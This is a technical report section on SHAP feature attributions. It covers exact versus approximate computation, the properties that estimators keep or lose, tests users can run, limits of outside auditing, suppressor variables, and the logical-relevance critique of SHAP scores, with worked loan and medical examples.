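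Making the methods agree does not make their explanations correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control while training a model, and does not assess which explanations are right. More agreement may spare a lender from having to account for conflicting explanations, but two explainers could both attribute the refusal to the applicant's income and miss that the savings ruled out the loan.

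## Whether the software keeps the properties of the exact value

The SHAP scores worked out so far were exact, which is easy with two or three features. A real model may have thirty, and software then returns either an estimate or the exact answer to a slightly different problem. The uniqueness theorem covers neither, so a user has to find out which criteria each program still meets.

### When exact scores are affordable

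The Shapley formula gives every coalition a positive weight, so a program that can only query the model must evaluate all $2^d$ coalitions to be right for every model. Any coalition it skipped might be the only one in which a feature matters. With thirty features and 100 background records, one explanation would take over 100 billion runs of the model.

A program with access to the model's internals may be able to avoid this. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that if the features are independent, computing the scores is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency. Since the scores add up to the prediction minus the average, anyone who has the scores and the prediction can work out the average.

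For the other direction, take yes/no features and set feature $i$ aside. Make each of the other $d-1$ features known with probability $q$, and otherwise draw its value as usual. The average output is then

$$A(q) = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} q^k (1-q)^{d-1-k}\, V_k$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of $k$ features. Computing $A(q)$ for $d$ different values of $q$ gives $d$ linear equations in the $d$ unknown totals. The Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size, so $i$'s score needs nothing more than these totals, once with $i$ known and once with $i$ absent. For thirty features, 60 averages per score replace a billion coalitions.

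The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees such as random forests. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks with sigmoid units, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For logistic regression, this result applies to the predicted probability. The log odds of the same model are a linear function, and their exact scores take one multiplication per feature. A lender can therefore avoid the problem by explaining the log odds, but few applicants understand scores in that unit.

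With conditional value functions, exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even when the model is simple. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing them is #P-hard when the distribution is a table of records, even for models that return one of their inputs unchanged.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores for decision trees and a wider class of logical circuits, again with independent features. It also shows that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the scores for all rules of the form "approve if A and B, or if C and D", or even reliably tell which of two features scores higher.

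The result from Arenas and colleagues matters little for most uses of sampling, because it rules out only approximations whose error is small relative to the score itself. Random sampling can still estimate a score of 0.3 to within 0.01. It can't guarantee to distinguish a score of 0.000001 from one of 0.000002, but few users need that.

### What a sample of coalitions preserves

KernelSHAP's constraint on the total makes its scores add up whatever coalitions the sample contains.

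The loan example shows how little this guarantees. The exact scores are 20 for income, 10 for savings and 0 for postcode. Suppose the sample contains only three coalitions: income alone (worth 10), savings alone (worth 0) and income with postcode (worth 10). With three features the weights are equal, so KernelSHAP minimises

$$(10 - \phi_{\text{inc}})^2 + (0 - \phi_{\text{sav}})^2 + (10 - \phi_{\text{inc}} - \phi_{\text{post}})^2$$

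subject to a total of 30. The constraint turns the last term into $(\phi_{\text{sav}} - 20)^2$, and the solution is 10, 10 and 10. The sum is perfect, and postcode, which the formula ignores, gets a third of the credit. No one would use so small a sample for three features, but with thirty features any affordable sample leaves out nearly all the coalitions.

Another common estimator averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of orders of arrival. If the program uses the same value for a coalition each time, efficiency and the null player criterion hold exactly even with a single sampled order, whereas KernelSHAP guarantees only efficiency. Neither method preserves symmetry. If the only sampled order puts income first, savings receives all 20 joint points, and this imbalance disappears only as the number of orders grows.

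For all these methods, halving the typical error takes about four times as many sampled coalitions. Liu and colleagues show that KernelSHAP's regression, plain weighted averages and several other estimators have the same form of leading error, which depends on the coalitions they sample and on how well a simple stand-in function approximates $v$.

A software setting can distort the attributions more than sampling does. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the KernelSHAP library by default selects features with AIC, a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra features. Unselected features get an attribution of exactly zero. The study turned selection off because 1,500 coalitions were ample for its 12 features and the zeros would have created ties in its rankings.

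When feature selection is on, a zero can mean that the model ignores the feature, that the feature's effects cancel out, or that the program dropped it to simplify the regression. If the program still requires the remaining attributions to sum to the full total, they also include the dropped feature's share. Additivity can fail too, as it does when LIME limits the number of features. Anyone who wants to read a zero as "not used" should first check this setting in the installed version.

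### TreeSHAP and splits that make no difference

TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, computes its scores without sampling coalitions. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Sarpong and Commey note that it supports two value functions, the interventional one and a *path-dependent* one. The path-dependent one needs no background data because it uses the number of training records that passed through each branch of the tree.

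The path-dependent version computes $v(S)$ by walking down from the root. At a split on a known feature it follows the applicant's branch, and at a split on an absent feature it averages both branches, weighted by their record counts. Its inventors presented the result as the conditional expectation, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six records: two at (0, 0), one at (0, 1), one at (1, 0) and two at (1, 1). The tree splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$. When only $x_2 = 0$ is known, the conditional expectation weights the outputs for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$ by 2/3 and 1/3, because two of the three records with $x_2 = 0$ have $x_1 = 0$. The algorithm weights them equally, because half of all the records go each way at the first split. The exact conditional problem is #P-hard, so a small repair is unlikely to fix this.

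If no tree splits on a feature, the walk is the same whether that feature is known or not, so its score is zero. It is less safe to assume that a feature scores zero whenever changing it never changes the prediction. Take the same records and tree, and let every leaf return $x_2$. The first split, on $x_1$, then makes no difference to any prediction. For the input (1, 1), the walk gives

| Known features | Tree that splits on $x_1$, then $x_2$ | Tree that splits only on $x_2$ |
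|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **0.08, 0.42** | **0, 0.50** |

Both trees compute the same function, but the path-dependent scores differ, and in the first tree an input with no effect gets credit. Such trees can arise in practice because random forests usually choose each split from only some of the features, so a tree may have to split on $x_1$ first if $x_2$ is unavailable. The interventional version gives 0 and 0.50 for both trees, since it depends only on the function. An auditor who wants to show that a forest ignores postcode should use that version.

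### Models that answer at random

A language model may give a different answer each time it sees the same prompt, so a coalition has no single value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, study what this does to the criteria. In their experiments the features are a patient's symptoms. They ask the model for a likely diagnosis with only some of the symptoms in the prompt, and measure how similar the answer is to the one it gave with all of them. That similarity is the coalition's value. They prove which criteria survive in four variants:

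| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, one stored answer per coalition | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window over three neighbouring features | no | no | yes | about 64 |
| Removal of one feature at a time | no | yes | yes | 11 |

In the first variant, efficiency fails because the sum adds each intermediate coalition's value in some places and subtracts it in others. These terms cancel only if the value is the same each time. Storing the values and reusing them restores the cancellation and eliminates nine tenths of the calls.

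The sliding window computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features while keeping all the others in the prompt, then averages over the windows. Naudot and colleagues argue that this method violates efficiency and symmetry, using a game with four features ($a$ to $d$) in which $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are worth 1, the full set is worth 2 and every other set is worth 0. Their arithmetic leaves out the features outside the window, although their algorithm keeps them. With those features included, windows of two give $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ scores of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The method still violates both properties, since the scores total 3.25 instead of 2, and $a$ and $c$ score differently although they are interchangeable.

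The two "yes" columns are weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues describe symmetry and the null player criterion as "if observed, then guaranteed". For the null player criterion, this means that a symptom must score zero if adding it never changed the measured similarity. But suppose a headache has no effect on how the model answers. The prompts with and without it still get separate random answers, which will rarely be equally similar to the reference, so the headache will usually get a non-zero score in every variant, including the one with stored answers. Averaging many answers per prompt shrinks that score, and storing the averages would also preserve efficiency. Storing a single answer per prompt makes the scores add up but hides how much the system's answers vary, a drawback Naudot and colleagues acknowledge.

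### A cheaper rule with its own criteria

Another response to the cost is to stop estimating the Shapley value and use a rule that needs fewer coalitions. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose one that looks only at coalitions with no features, one feature, all features but one, or all features. That makes $2d+2$ coalitions, or 62 for thirty features. Each feature first gets the average of what it adds alone and what it adds last:

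$$b_i = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

If the scores do not add up to the total, the rule then splits the difference equally among the features for which at least one of these two contributions is non-zero. In the loan example, income adds 10 on its own and 30 when added last, savings adds 0 and 20, and postcode adds 0 both times. The scores are 20, 10 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. Hiraki and colleagues prove that the rule always gives the Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features.

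When more than two features interact, ESENSC scores can differ from Shapley values. Suppose features A, B and C add 12 points only when all three are present, and D always adds 10. The Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 10. ESENSC starts from 6, 6, 6 and 10, which is 6 points too many, and subtracts 1.5 from each feature. D ends up with 8.5, although it adds exactly 10 to every coalition. ESENSC also breaks additivity. Scored separately, the 12-point game gives 4, 4, 4 and 0, and the 10-point game gives D 10. These scores add up to the Shapley values, not to the ESENSC scores for the combined game. A forest's ESENSC scores therefore need not be the averages of its trees' scores.

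ESENSC can also give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. For example, a guarantor might add 12 points for an applicant who has savings but no high income, and nothing for anyone else. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor adds nothing when added first or last, so ESENSC gives zero. The Shapley value gives 2, because in one order out of six the guarantor is added after the savings and before the income. Hiraki and colleagues also construct a game in which adding a feature never lowers the output, but its ESENSC score is −0.05.

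ESENSC has its own uniqueness theorem. With four or more features, it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, the null player criterion, equal splitting of pairwise interactions, a weakened condition on differences between two features' scores, and a limit of $2d+2$ on the number of coalitions that can affect the result. The Shapley value meets all of these except the limit. It is hard to see why anyone would want the limit except to reduce computation, but the theorem is still useful because it shows what a user must give up to meet it.

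Hiraki and colleagues compared ESENSC with exact interventional SHAP on house prices and credit records, using up to 16 features. ESENSC's deviations were small, and its rankings correlated closely with the exact ones, generally better than those of KernelSHAP and random-order sampling. At 16 features, random-order sampling had 330 model evaluations, while ESENSC needs only 34 coalition values. The credit data are the better test because the house-price data have only eight real features, and the rest are random noise. Close agreement on the credit data suggests that interactions among three or more features were weak in these models, or roughly balanced across features. It doesn't show whether the same holds for other models.

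### Tests a user can run

A user who doesn't want to rely on published comparisons can test a program directly.

The quickest test is to check the sum. It can't reveal poor estimates from KernelSHAP, and Sarpong and Commey call such a check trivial for any method that passes it by design. It can still catch mistakes in the setup, such as comparing scores for the log odds with a predicted probability.

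A more informative test is to give the explainer an extra column of random numbers and delete it just before the data reach the model. Because the column is unused and unrelated to everything else, its exact score is zero under both interventional and conditional value functions, and any other score is an error. Repeating the test a few times shows how large these errors can be. If a real feature's score is smaller than that, there is no good evidence that its exact score differs from zero. If the extra column is instead a copy of income, its exact score is still zero under an interventional value function but generally not under a conditional one, which makes this a practical way to find out which one an undocumented program uses.

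One can test symmetry by duplicating an input and making the model use the average of the two copies. If the copies also have identical values in the background data, their exact scores are equal, and any gap between the computed scores is estimation error. Otherwise, even exact interventional scores may differ.

Additivity can be tested by explaining two models and a third that returns the average of their outputs, using the same background data and random seed for all three. The third model's attributions should equal the average of the other two models' attributions. KernelSHAP without feature selection should pass to within rounding, because the same seed gives the same sampled coalitions. With different seeds, a failure may be only sampling noise.

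When a model has about ten features, a better option is to compute all the coalitions once (1,024 for ten features) and compare the program's scores with the exact ones. This tests every score directly.

A single failure in any of these tests, beyond sampling noise, refutes the claim that the program meets the criterion, but a pass establishes much less. To prove that postcode is a null player among thirty features, a tester with query access would have to compare $v(S)$ with and without postcode for all $2^{29}$ coalitions of the other features, about 537 million. If postcode matters in only one of them, a thousand random checks have about a two-in-a-million chance of finding it. If none of the thousand checks shows a change, the tester can be 95% confident that postcode matters in fewer than about 0.3% of coalitions. That may be enough to call its influence rare, but a regulator who asks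 whether the model ever uses postcode needs to inspect the model itself.

### Auditing explanations from outside

Applicants and consumer groups can't run most of these tests, because they see only decisions and the explanations given for them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether they could detect made-up explanations by pooling this information.

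In their framework, an explanation of the decision for $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should imitate the model $f$ there. The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the two disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(X) \neq f(X) \mid X \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses a tolerance and tries to estimate how often the local loss exceeds it. The data are a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the explanation for each.

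Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed to audit explanations grows as their regions shrink. To check one explanation, the auditor needs data on other people in its region. A region that fixes ten independent features to within a quartile holds about one person in a million, so a sample of 100,000 people will usually contain nobody else in that region. They also prove that auditing becomes feasible when the regions are reasonably large. In high-dimensional applications, though, the regions are often exponentially small in the number of features. They conclude that outsiders would need an auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data.

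The framework covers LIME, gradient methods and Anchors, which explains a decision by a rule that holds around the input. It does not cover SHAP, because a list of Shapley values comes with neither a region nor a local classifier. The theorem therefore does not show that SHAP is impossible to audit, but SHAP is hardly easier to audit than the methods it covers. Outsiders can subtract the sum of the scores from each prediction and check that the result, the reference output, is the same for everyone. A dishonest lender can pass this check by inventing all the scores but one and setting the last to make the total right. To check the individual scores, an auditor needs the background data and permission to run the model on mixed inputs.

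### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The first items define the question: which model and output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and what reference the scores use. The choice of output matters because a probability and its log odds can produce different rankings and require different amounts of computation for exact scores. The next items cover the value function, how the program samples coalitions, which criteria the method meets and fails, the number of samples, the random seeds, and the size of the sampling error. The last items are a check that the scores change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply to the case.

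The item on criteria is useful only if authors answer it for the program they ran. The statement "KernelSHAP satisfies the null player criterion" is true of the exact value but false of the estimate in the loan example. Approximations are also easy to miss. In their own illustration, Sarpong and Commey explain a credit-risk model using interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records from the training data, and report "exact computation; no sampling error". The scores are exact for those 1,000 records. But if the lender means to compare the applicant with everyone in the training data, the records are a sample, and another 1,000 would give somewhat different scores.

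## What it means to say that a feature matters

Suppose an exact calculation gives postcode a SHAP score of zero in a lender's model. A regulator might conclude that the model ignores postcode, that postcode has nothing to do with who repays, that the lender could delete the column without losing accuracy, or that moving house would not affect anyone's ability to repay. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

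### A useful feature unrelated to the outcome

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a feature improves a model's predictions although it has no association with the outcome. A disease raises blood pressure, and so does age, but the disease is equally common at every age. A model can detect the disease better if it corrects the blood pressure reading for age. Statisticians call a feature like age a *suppressor variable*.

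In a small version, the signal $z$ is 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and the noise $\eta$ is 1 for an old patient and −1 for a young one. All four combinations are equally common. Blood pressure, measured relative to its average, is $x_1 = z + \eta$, and age is $x_2 = \eta$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$, so it is always right.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five senses in which a feature $X_j$ can be irrelevant. Here $Y$ is the outcome to be predicted, $X_{-j}$ is all the other features, $R^*$ is the lowest error that a chosen class of models can reach, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest error without $X_j$.

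| The feature is irrelevant if | In symbols | Is age irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| the function ignores it | $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input | no |
| it is independent of the outcome | $Y \perp X_j$ | yes |
| it adds nothing once the others are known | $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$ | no |
| dropping it costs no accuracy | $R^*_{-j} = R^*$ | no |
| intervening on it has no effect on the outcome | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = a))$ is the same for every $a$ | yes |

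Half of the old patients and half of the young ones are ill, so age alone does not help predict illness. But among patients with a reading of 0, who make up half of the total, all the young ones are ill and all the old ones are healthy. Without age, the best possible model can do no better than chance on these patients, and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

The Shapley scores, measured from the average output of 0, are as follows:

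| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill, old | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| ill, young | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| healthy, old | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| healthy, young | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

For a young patient who is ill, the interventional version gives age all the credit. Averaged over the four patients, the two features have scores of the same size. The conditional version gives age less, but not always zero. Causal Shapley values, which account for the effect of age on blood pressure, don't help either. They give the young ill patient 0.5 for each feature, because in one of the two orders blood pressure is fixed first and so doesn't respond when age changes.

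Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived general formulas for this kind of problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In their model, both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, but only $x_1$ also contains the signal. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of $x_1$. If $c = 0.9$ and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$, the unrelated feature's weight is 2.7 times as large as the informative one's. Its interventional score is that weight times its value, and LIME's coefficients also approximately follow the weights. Users therefore can't exclude suppressors by looking only at the top-ranked features.

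Haufe and colleagues conclude that popular attribution methods lack the *statistical association property*, under which a non-zero score would indicate that the feature is associated with the outcome. They argue that people rely on this property whenever they use scores to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose treatments. Their case is strongest for checking a model against expert knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted doctors to compare LIME's list of symptoms with their own knowledge of flu. A doctor who knows that age is not associated with a disease, but sees it at the top of the list, might reject a model that is using age correctly.

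The scores can still be true of the model, since its output changes when age is changed and blood pressure is held fixed. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and by that standard age should get a score. They object to inferring from "the model uses age" that "age is a sign of the disease". The usual faithfulness test, which deletes a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, would not reveal this mistake, because deleting age does make the model less accurate.

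The same numbers can describe an audit for discrimination. Let $z$ be ability, and suppose a test is biased so that one group scores a point too high and the other a point too low. An employer's model uses group membership, $x_2$, to subtract the bias. Its output is then statistically independent of group, which satisfies the fairness criterion called demographic parity. Raskutti and colleagues treat that criterion as one of their kinds of irrelevance, applied to the prediction instead of the outcome. Yet group membership gets scores of 1 and −1, which an auditor might take as evidence of discrimination. Someone who thinks the employer must never use group membership can still object to how the model works, but not to a difference in results between the groups.

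Some methods give suppressors zero credit. One scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. But covariance also gives credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses. Wilming and colleagues also found a value function that gives the suppressor zero, by multiplying each feature's weight by the feature's correlation with the outcome. But this describes a whole dataset, so a doctor can't use it to explain why one patient got a particular prediction.

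### When the five senses agree

The choice of sense matters less when some of the senses coincide. If the outcome is an exact and reasonably smooth function of the features, and no feature is determined by the others, then a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features exactly when the function does not depend on it. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, get the same equivalence when the outcome also contains independent noise that averages to zero. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, as in a drug trial, then the feature is independent of the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it.

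Dropping a feature does not reduce accuracy exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide, provided that the class of models is rich enough and the error measure penalises every departure from the true probabilities. Raskutti and colleagues show how this can fail when the class is too limited. Suppose $x_2 = x_1^2$ and the outcome equals $x_2$. Since $x_1$ determines $x_2$, $x_2$ adds no information, but a linear model still loses accuracy without it because it cannot square $x_1$.

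The senses also lead to different answers in two common situations. If one feature is an exact copy of another and the model averages the two, the function uses both, although either could be removed without any loss. In the earlier example of the course and the certificate, the course matters causally but adds nothing for a forecaster who already knows about the certificate.

These equivalences concern the true relationship between features and outcome, but SHAP scores describe a trained model, which may have learned something else. A lender who wants to conclude that postcode does not predict repayment because the model does not use postcode therefore also needs evidence that the model has learned the true relationship well.

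Raskutti and colleagues also compared twelve methods on real data, using a random forest that distinguished two types of tumour in 461 samples. A method based on the model's slopes gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, because the predicted probability changed sharply with it. A method that tests whether a feature adds anything to the others did not identify it as important. A biologist could reasonably follow up either result, but the two results would support different experiments.

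### What a zero score proves

The null player criterion requires a null player to score zero, but a feature that scores zero need not be a null player, because its positive contributions can cancel its negative ones. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) traces the problem to the value function. For a single prediction, learning the value of one more feature can move the expected output up or down. If contributions could never be negative, an average of zero would mean that all of them were zero.

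With independent features, looking at more inputs solves this problem. Suppose a feature's interventional score is zero for every possible input. Each score is a sum of shares in group dividends, and a group's dividend averages to zero over the values of any one member. Averaging the feature's scores over the values of all the other features therefore leaves only the feature's own dividend, which must be zero. Averaging over all the other features but one then leaves only its share of the dividend for that pair, which must also be zero. Repeating this for larger groups shows that every dividend involving the feature is zero, so the function does not depend on the feature.

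A feature can have a SHAP score of zero on every real record even when the model depends on it. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs data that lie on a ring and a function that depends on both features, but the first feature's interventional score is zero at every point of the ring. It does this by choosing suitable outputs for impossible inputs away from the ring, which interventional SHAP also uses to compute the scores. The feature's scores at those impossible inputs are not zero. Data scientists often average the size of SHAP scores over a dataset and delete features with a low average, and this example shows that they could delete one the model needs.

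Methods that divide a model's accuracy over a whole dataset among its features, such as SAGE, have the opposite problem. Suppose $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects $X_3$, which affects the outcome, with some noise added at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing to the prediction, but SAGE still gives them credit because they improve accuracy in coalitions without $X_3$. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations of two such chains, SAGE did worse than every other method at excluding the earlier variables.

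Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to this kind of credit. They propose, as a minimal requirement, that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds nothing to the other features. In their test, two features had a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depended only on the first, yet SAGE gave the second a clearly non-zero score. The requirement suits someone looking for the smallest useful set of measurements. It is less suitable when two features are nearly identical, because each adds almost nothing to the other and both can look unimportant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature exactly duplicates another.

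MinShap, which uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average contribution, gave no importance to the earlier links in the simulated chains. But when features mattered only in pairs, MinShap gave zero to all of them, because each one contributes nothing without its partner.

The table below brings these cases together, assuming exact scores throughout.

| Type of score | What is enough to make it zero | What a zero proves |
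|---|---|---|
| Interventional, for one input | the function ignores the feature | nothing definite |
| Interventional, for every possible input, with independent features | the function ignores the feature | the function ignores the feature |
| Conditional, for one input | the function ignores the feature, and the feature is independent of all the others | nothing definite |
| Accuracy over a dataset, with the best predictor for each coalition | the feature never improves accuracy in any coalition | dropping the feature costs no accuracy |
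| Causal, for one input | intervening on the feature changes nothing, whichever others are already fixed | nothing definite |

The last condition has to cover every coalition. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips is heads, setting either coin alone leaves the average output at ½. Setting the second coin after the first determines the output, so both coins get a non-zero score.

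### Relevance to one applicant

An applicant usually wants to know which features mattered in one decision, a narrower question than whether the model ever uses a feature. Suppose a lender has separate formulas for homeowners and renters. Renters get 40 points for a clean rent record, and the homeowners' formula does not use the record. Half of all applicants own their home, half have a clean record, and the two are independent.

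SHAP gives a homeowner 5 points for a clean record. If home ownership is not yet known, there is a 50% chance that the renters' formula applies, so learning about the record raises the expected output by 10. If home ownership is already known, the record adds nothing. Each case occurs in half of the orders in which the two features can be revealed, and SHAP averages over them. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks, and find the same fault in LIME. The fault arises even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

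In this case the lender can fix the problem by comparing the homeowner only with other homeowners, because the renters' formula is then never used. This is harder in a neural network with thousands of linear pieces, where nobody knows in advance which group is the right one to compare with. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping inputs for which the same features matter and giving each input the importance scores of its group.

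Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé instead use logic to define relevance to one prediction. A set of features is *sufficient* for the prediction on input $x$ if fixing those features at their values in $x$ guarantees the output, whatever values the remaining features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is *logically relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. For the homeowner, fixing home ownership and the entries in the homeowners' formula guarantees the score, so the rent record is irrelevant unless the two formulas happen to agree.

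Equivalently, a feature is logically relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that could alter the prediction if they took other values. Logical relevance therefore covers both what guarantees a prediction and what could change it.

### The two-feature tree

The critics' clearest example is the small regression tree from the start of the report, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) work through in full in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. The tree outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −½ if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. All four inputs are equally likely, and the prediction to explain is the output of 1 for (1, 1).

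Fixing $x_1$ guarantees this output. Fixing $x_2$ doesn't, because the output could still be 3/2. The only smallest sufficient set is therefore $\{x_1\}$, which makes $x_1$ logically relevant and $x_2$ irrelevant. The average outputs that SHAP uses are

$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac34, \qquad v(\{1\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac54, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

and the scores follow:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac54\bigr) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$$

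The contributions of +¼ and −¼ from $x_1$ cancel.

The scores satisfy all four of Shapley's criteria. They add up to ¼, the prediction minus the average. The null player and symmetry criteria do not constrain the scores directly, because neither feature is a null player and the two are not interchangeable. Additivity holds, as it does for any Shapley value.

The argument against SHAP has four premises:

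1. For the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the prediction, and changing $x_2$ alone never alters it.
2. A feature influences a prediction exactly when it is logically relevant to it.
3. An attribution method should give a score of zero to the features that do not influence the prediction, and only to those.
4. The exact SHAP scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

It follows that SHAP misrepresents which feature influenced the prediction. Premises 1 and 4 are arithmetic. Létoffé and colleagues support premise 3 by citing an early paper on Shapley explanations, in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko took a zero to mean no contribution. Many users also read a zero that way.

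A defender of SHAP can reject premise 2. SHAP measures how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over the orders in which the values can be revealed. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should expect an output of 1.25 instead of 0.75, so $x_2$ does carry information about the output. Logical relevance also doesn't distinguish between a feature that changes the output in one case out of a million and one that changes it half the time, since both count as relevant.

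This is a good defence of the calculation, but not of the way people use it. A reader who ranks the features by score will name the wrong one as having settled this prediction. Checking the single-reference scores, as Merrick and Taly recommend, would help here. The feature $x_1$ scores +½ against (0, 0) and −½ against (0, 1), which shows that its score is zero because opposite effects cancel out.

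The exact zero is a coincidence, but the reversed ranking is not. Write $a$ for the output at (0, 0) and $b$ for the output at (0, 1). The scores are then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{4 - a - 3b}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b - a}{8}$$

$x_1$ gets an attribution of zero only if $a + 3b = 4$, but if $a$ stays at −½, $x_2$ outranks $x_1$ for any $b$ between 1 and 2.5. In this family of models, the reversal happens when switching off $x_1$ can move the output either up or down, depending on $x_2$, and $a$ is further from the prediction than $b$. It can't happen if switching off $x_1$ always lowers the output, as losing one's income would in most loan models.

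The problem also arises when features aren't yes/no. In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues give a continuous model with two real-valued inputs. Fixing the first input at 1 guarantees an output of 1, yet the first input scores 0 and the second scores ½.

### The corrected scores

In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva published their criticism under titles such as *A refutation of Shapley values for explainability*. The critics now put the blame elsewhere. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that the fault lies in the value function and keeps the Shapley value itself. The proposed replacement is

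$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } x_S \text{ guarantees an output similar to } f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a classifier, "similar" means the same class. For a numerical output, it means within a tolerance $\delta$ that the user chooses.

With a tolerance of zero, the tree gives $v_a(\varnothing) = 0$, $v_a(\{1\}) = 1$, $v_a(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v_a(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as the critics want. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 and count a difference of exactly 0.5 as similar, so the output 3/2 counts as similar to 1. Fixing $x_2$ is then sufficient too, and each feature gets ½. They get their intended result only if the tolerance is below 0.5.

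Under this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no smallest sufficient set. Fixing one more feature can never destroy a guarantee, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. A member of a smallest sufficient set contributes 1 when it joins the rest of that set, so its score is positive. Conversely, if a feature ever contributes 1, it has turned an insufficient set into a sufficient one, and the new set must contain a smallest sufficient set that includes the feature.

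In the loan example, the applicant's 30 points depend on both income and savings, so the only smallest sufficient set contains both, and the corrected scores are ½, ½ and 0 instead of 20, 10 and 0. They no longer show that income adds 10 points by itself. If the lender treats outputs within 20 points as similar, fixing income is enough, and the scores become 1, 0 and 0. The total is 1 in both cases, so the scores do not divide the gap between the prediction and a reference output. They are also never negative, so they can't show whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant.

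Additivity across models also fails, even though the scores are Shapley values. The loan formula's two terms get scores of (1, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0) separately, which average to (¾, ¼, 0), but a model that returns the average of the two terms gets (½, ½, 0). The corrected scores therefore lose the advantage that additivity gives in explaining random forests.

The corrected scores are also harder to compute exactly. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some logical circuits whose SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute when features are independent, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The guarantee also covers every combination of inputs, including impossible ones, so a feature may count as relevant only because of people who could not exist.

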